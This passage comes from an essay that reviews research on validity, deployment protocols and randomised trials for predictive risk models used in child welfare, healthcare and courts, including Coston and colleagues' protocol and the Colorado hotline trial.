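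The same calculation applies when a model is used on a new population. A lender entering a new country can reweight its existing customers to resemble applicants there, but it also never saw whether the people it refused at home would have repaid. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) corrects for both the different population and the missing outcomes by multiplying two weights. The first is how common a person's features are in the new population relative to the old one, and the second is one divided by the chance that the old records include the person's outcome. Someone whose features are twice as common in the new country, and who had a one in four chance of having a recorded outcome, counts eight times. Large weights like this make estimates unstable, so the paper adds a correction similar to the doubly robust one.

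They tested the method on intensive care records from several American hospitals, training models at one and estimating their error at three others with different patients. With simulated outcomes, where the true error was known, their estimates were the least biased at all three. With real outcomes, recorded only if a clinician had ordered the relevant blood test, the uncorrected error estimate was significantly lower than theirs for one heart marker at two hospitals and for low blood oxygen at one. These differences show that the correction can change the estimate, but not whether it is accurate, because the untested patients' outcomes are unknown. When they simulated a hidden factor that affected both testing and outcomes, every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger.

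### Five biases in one diagram

These problems tend to occur together. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, a group that also includes Coston and Holstein, place them in a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first affects the second. The diagram contains the recorded features (*X*), information that the model lacks (*Z*), the decision (*D*), the outcome people care about (*Y*\*) and its recorded proxy (*Y*). Five biases follow from the ways these can be connected:

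| Bias | Connection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | *Y*\* differs systematically from *Y* | Costs understate illness |
| Intervention effects | *D* affects *Y*\* and *Y* | Investigation reduces harm |
| Selective labels | *D* determines whether anyone sees the outcome | A refused applicant can't default |
| Selection bias | *X* or *Z* affects *D* | Judges release some groups more often |
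| Confounding | *Z* affects both *D* and the outcome | A caseworker acts on an unlogged remark |

The diagram helps people decide which problems to worry about. If the decision has no effect on the outcome, only measurement error remains. Unrecorded information is then useful, because a person who has it can correct the model.

Guerdan and colleagues also used the diagram to review experiments on how people make decisions with a model's help. Of 72 studies, 66 assumed that the proxy was the true target, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. In one of these, participants estimated the number of jellybeans, which no decision can change. Of the other six studies, two looked at information the model lacked, two at omitted payoffs, one at measurement error and one at selection bias. None varied the effect of the decision on the outcome,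 and none combined several biases.

When an agency's staff often override a model, they may be irrationally averse to algorithms, or they may have noticed that the model predicts the wrong target. Guerdan and his co-authors knew of no experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. For example, if a hotline worker sends an investigator to a child in immediate danger, and no court removes the child from home in the next two years, an experiment that grades decisions against removals will count the worker's decision as wrong.

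## From validity to the decision whether to deploy

An agency that knows how a model can lose validity still has to decide whether to use one. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* ends with a protocol for making that decision. It consists of five sets of questions, with invented answers from a child welfare agency considering a hotline model. Coston and colleagues present the protocol as an outline and leave the detailed questions to later work with practitioners.

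### The protocol, with a hotline as the example

The first set of questions is about the decision itself. In Coston and colleagues' sample answers, a call worker should send an investigator if the child may be in immediate danger, or at risk of harm or neglect later. Respondents also describe the decisions before and after this one. In this example, someone first decides to phone the hotline, and after an investigation the agency decides whether to offer the family services.

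The second set, on construct validity, includes a thought experiment in which respondents say what they would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future. The sample agency would ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Respondents then list the outcomes they have on record, and explain how each differs from the oracle's answer and for which families it differs most. The agency lists two, a repeat call within six months and removal from home within two years. It notes that repeat calls are more likely for poor families and families of colour, whatever the real risk, and that it has removals on record only for families it has investigated.

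The oracle question is useful because it makes people name the construct before they settle for whatever is in the database. But the sample answer omits immediate danger, one of the two reasons for investigating. The agency also asks for an ordinary prediction when it needs a counterfactual one about what will happen if nobody investigates. Coston and colleagues raise this point in follow-up questions about how the decision affects the outcome, but it belongs in the oracle question.

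For internal validity, respondents are asked to identify recorded features that could plausibly raise or lower the risk, and to give evidence for each. The sample agency names an earlier finding of neglect as a risk factor and regular care by a grandmother as a protective factor. It gives reasons for both but no evidence, and a real agency in a hurry might well do the same.

Assessing external validity requires comparing the people in the data with the people the model will score. The agency has reports to the state hotline from 2015 to 2020 and wants to use the model for at least the next five years. But in mid-2019 the state began requiring teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse, and the number of calls rose. About three quarters of the period the data covers therefore predates the change.

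Finally, respondents weigh these problems against the benefits they expect. The sample agency hopes the model will summarise records that screeners have no time to read and flag children they would otherwise miss. It doesn't mention any harms, such as unnecessary investigations of families.

### No pass mark

Coston and colleagues want answers to the protocol's questions from everyone involved in adopting the algorithm, including developers, procurement staff, managers, frontline workers and community members. If the agency publishes the answers, outsiders can judge more than whether the model looks sensible. An independent board could also review them, much as institutional review boards assess research on human subjects, though the reviewers' own biases might make its judgements inconsistent. Coston and colleagues stress that the protocol cannot justify an algorithm by itself, and that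 agencies should repeat it as conditions change.

Coston and colleagues give no rule for turning the answers to the protocol's questions into a decision. The sample agency has one biased proxy, another that is missing for most uninvestigated families, and a population that has changed, but it could not tell from the protocol whether to go ahead. Leaving this open may be reasonable, since the tolerable amount of mismatch depends on the stakes and on how well screeners manage without a model. But an agency could answer every question honestly, discover serious problems and deploy the model anyway. The protocol is therefore open to much the same complaint that Coston and colleagues make about checklists.

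### Bringing in law and policy

The same five researchers developed the idea in two more papers. In their 2023 position paper, Kawakami and colleagues argue that an agency often cannot settle questions of validity without considering law and policy. Whether a model captures the right notion of risk depends on how the law defines risk and on the rules that screeners must follow. But developers often think about policy only after they have built the model.

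The Colorado county's model in *Better Together?*, for example, predicts removal mainly from a family's history and does not use the current allegation. A child with no history may therefore get a low score even if a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. A child with a long history will probably get a high score, but workers should not investigate if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Both scores could be accurate predictions of removal. The county addressed this through policy, by training workers on examples like these and leaving the decision to them.

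The second paper, *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), drew on eight months of interviews and design sessions with 32 people, mainly from four public agencies and three advocacy groups. They included seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates. The researchers and participants produced 132 questions for an agency to discuss before it commits to a tool: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on governance. Validity no longer has its own section, and some questions go well beyond it, such as one about what problems a tool might cause elsewhere if it worked perfectly.

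A facilitator chooses the topics and participants, runs a workshop on some of the questions, and writes a report with a recommendation and the main arguments against it. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments. The process originally required participants to reach a consensus before a project could move forward, but agency staff and others told the researchers that this might be impractical.

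One developer described the sort of project that an early discussion might stop. Managers had asked for a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any, and seemed to think of it as "this cool thing we could do". The developer realised the model would generate more referrals than the agency could investigate.

The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook. The project's web page, *Situate AI Guidebook*, still labels version 1 a work in progress. The only paper it lists, from 2024, does not test whether the questions change agencies' decisions.

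### How data scientists choose a target

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without such a process. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand. The team interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare about how they had chosen targets for past models, and gave each a hypothetical project to think through. The interviewees balanced five criteria: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, the resources a target requires, and portability, meaning how easily a definition transfers to other places.

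The interviewees tended to be flexible about validity but strict about performance. One went ahead with a project only if the model's AUC reached 0.7. Another wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found that heart problems were hard to predict, and switched to kidney problems. The model's inputs included kidney markers closely related to the definition of the new target, so it was unclear whether the model had found a real predictive signal. (The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee would have worried more about this in a clinic.) Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people are stricter about performance because they can measure it with a single number, whereas validity requires several kinds of evidence. If so, the protocol's lack of a pass mark is a practical weakness, because people are likely to relax a vague standard when it conflicts with a precise one.

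One interviewee abandoned a project because of a validity problem. The model predicted coeliac disease test results with good accuracy, but its data came from patients who already looked ill to their doctors, and the plan was to use it on everyone who came to the clinic. This mismatch didn't show up in the accuracy figures. The data scientist noticed it because of a personal interest in biostatistics, and later found a method well suited to the project's data.

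Guerdan and colleagues, who include Holstein, call their account a counterbalance to recent work on measurement in AI, and they cite the validity paper as part of that work. They object that the proposed solutions often assume a top-down process in which people define a construct, design a measure and then collect data. Data scientists usually start with records that someone else collected for another purpose, and learn what they can measure by working with those records. A rule that a team must fix its target before training a model would prevent this. Guerdan and colleagues prefer that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start. This would guard against what they call standard erosion, where a team lowers one standard a little further with each revision, and would give the team grounds to stop if no target met the standards.

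This challenges the protocol less than it seems to. The oracle question is top-down, but the questions that follow are about outcomes the agency already has. Minimum standards would also supply what the protocol lacks. The interviews are only indirect evidence about child welfare agencies or courts. The fifteen data scientists came from the researchers' professional networks, and two of them said they would be stricter about validity in a setting with higher stakes.

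### Testing outcomes directly

Screeners also make mistakes without a model, so a county could reasonably argue that it matters little whether a score measures harm, as long as showing it to screeners reduces harm to children. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a blog post about a working paper, likewise favours judging such systems as interventions rather than focusing on predictive accuracy. The obvious way to do that is a randomised trial.

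In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills report on a trial in one large Colorado county that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about six workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group, which was important because the average child was the subject of more than two reports during the trial.

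The January 2025 version of the paper reports a 29 per cent fall in hospital admissions for injury, not 21. The control group averaged 0.21 admissions per child, and access to the score reduced this by 0.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.11. These estimates come from the 3,431 children who entered in the first year. Grimon and Mills had not planned to use that subsample, but they report that the main hospital results hold in the full sample.

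The workers did not achieve this by investigating more of the high-scoring children. Notes from their meetings suggest that they paid more attention to the new allegation and to which adult had custody. Grimon and Mills also estimate that requiring investigations above a certain score would be unlikely to help. The benefit may therefore not have depended much on how well the score measures harm. A plain summary of each family's history might have worked just as well, but the trial did not include one.

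The score had a more direct effect in Northampton County, where Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo ran a 14-month trial with 4,752 child referrals. According to *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for the rest. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew. A third county, Douglas in Colorado, introduced its tool in February 2019 through a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

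Defenders of the validity perspective can reply that a trial needs valid measures too. The Northampton result relies on repeat referrals, the noisy outcome that the sample agency warned about. Referrals might also fall because children in foster care are no longer at home, where neighbours might notice and report concerns. The Colorado trial has better measures, but its clearest improvement was in injuries of all kinds, while admissions that doctors had coded as maltreatment were rare and barely changed. Avoidable emergency visits, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of neglect, fell by 0.02 per child from 0.17. That change was not statistically significant, although 77 per cent of the children had come to the county's attention through an allegation of neglect.

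Grimon and Mills checked whether families had merely become more reluctant to go to hospital. Total hospital use did not fall significantly, and neither did visits for cancer or COVID-19, the trial's placebo outcomes. In effect, they tested the discriminant validity of the trial's outcome rather than that of the model's target.

The reply doesn't defeat the objection, though. Injuries are an imperfect measure of harm, but a fall in injuries in a randomised trial is still better evidence for keeping a tool than anything an agency could write in answer to the protocol. The protocol is most useful earlier, before there is a tool to test, and it can help the agency choose what a trial should measure.

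### Accurate but illegitimate

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that even good predictions can be a poor basis for decisions. They define "predictive optimization" as automated decision-making in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an organisation acts on the prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. They identify seven recurring flaws that, according to the 2024 journal version, cause the approach "to fail on its own terms". They conclude that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws.

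Some of the flaws are validity problems under other names. For example, the developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial tool, used data from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in that data, so courts there detained too many people.

Other flaws would remain even if the predictions were perfect. One proposal for allocating donated kidneys would have scored patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. People whose kidneys failed when they were young would have had a better chance of getting one, so patients would have had less reason to look after their kidneys. Another such flaw is the lack of a way to challenge a decision. A Dutch algorithm led to 30,000 parents being wrongly accused of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and they had no recourse. A more accurate model would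 have led to fewer false accusations, but the people still wrongly accused would have needed a way to appeal.

A goal can be objectionable too. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, returns to the healthcare algorithm that used costs as a proxy for need. The health system may have wanted to cut costs, in which case the target matched its goal, although most people describe the case as one of a badly chosen proxy. The algorithm could then be valid under Coston and colleagues' definition, which depends on what the designer intends to measure.

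Coston and colleagues can accept all of this, because they treat validity as a minimum and leave room for other values. The difference is over the burden of proof, which Wang and colleagues place on the developer. That would give the protocol a rule that an agency doesn't deploy an algorithm if it can't resolve a serious problem.

That rule is easier to defend for software that makes decisions alone than for a score that workers are free to ignore. Refusing a tool also leaves the old process and its faults in place. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children more often than other low-scoring children, while teams with the score investigated both groups at about the same rate. This evidence is limited because county records list only about 170 of the children as Black.

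### When an agency wants to deploy anyway

Neither the protocol nor the guidebook will make much difference if managers have already made up their minds. Kawakami and colleagues raise this worry themselves. In their position paper, they ask whether regulation might be needed to give deliberation "teeth", and in their guidebook paper, they acknowledge that few organisations adopt responsible AI toolkits and that American agencies have no duty to document early discussions. Funding can also encourage agencies to deploy, as with the federal money on offer for predictive child welfare systems.

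Power within an agency also matters. A frontline worker told the guidebook's researchers that many social workers will stand up for their clients but not for themselves, and suggested that workers meet separately first and put their concerns in writing. A community advocate complained that agencies tend to start consultation only after the tool exists.

Agencies do sometimes drop a tool after deploying it, as at least one of the four that helped with the guidebook had. Wang and colleagues recount that Oregon withdrew its child welfare tool after criticism of racial bias in Allegheny's. The pressure on Oregon came from outside, which is a good reason to publish an agency's answers while it can still change course. An independent board could apply pressure too, but probably only if it could block an algorithm, as institutional review boards can block a study. Coston and colleagues don't specify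 whether their board would have that power.
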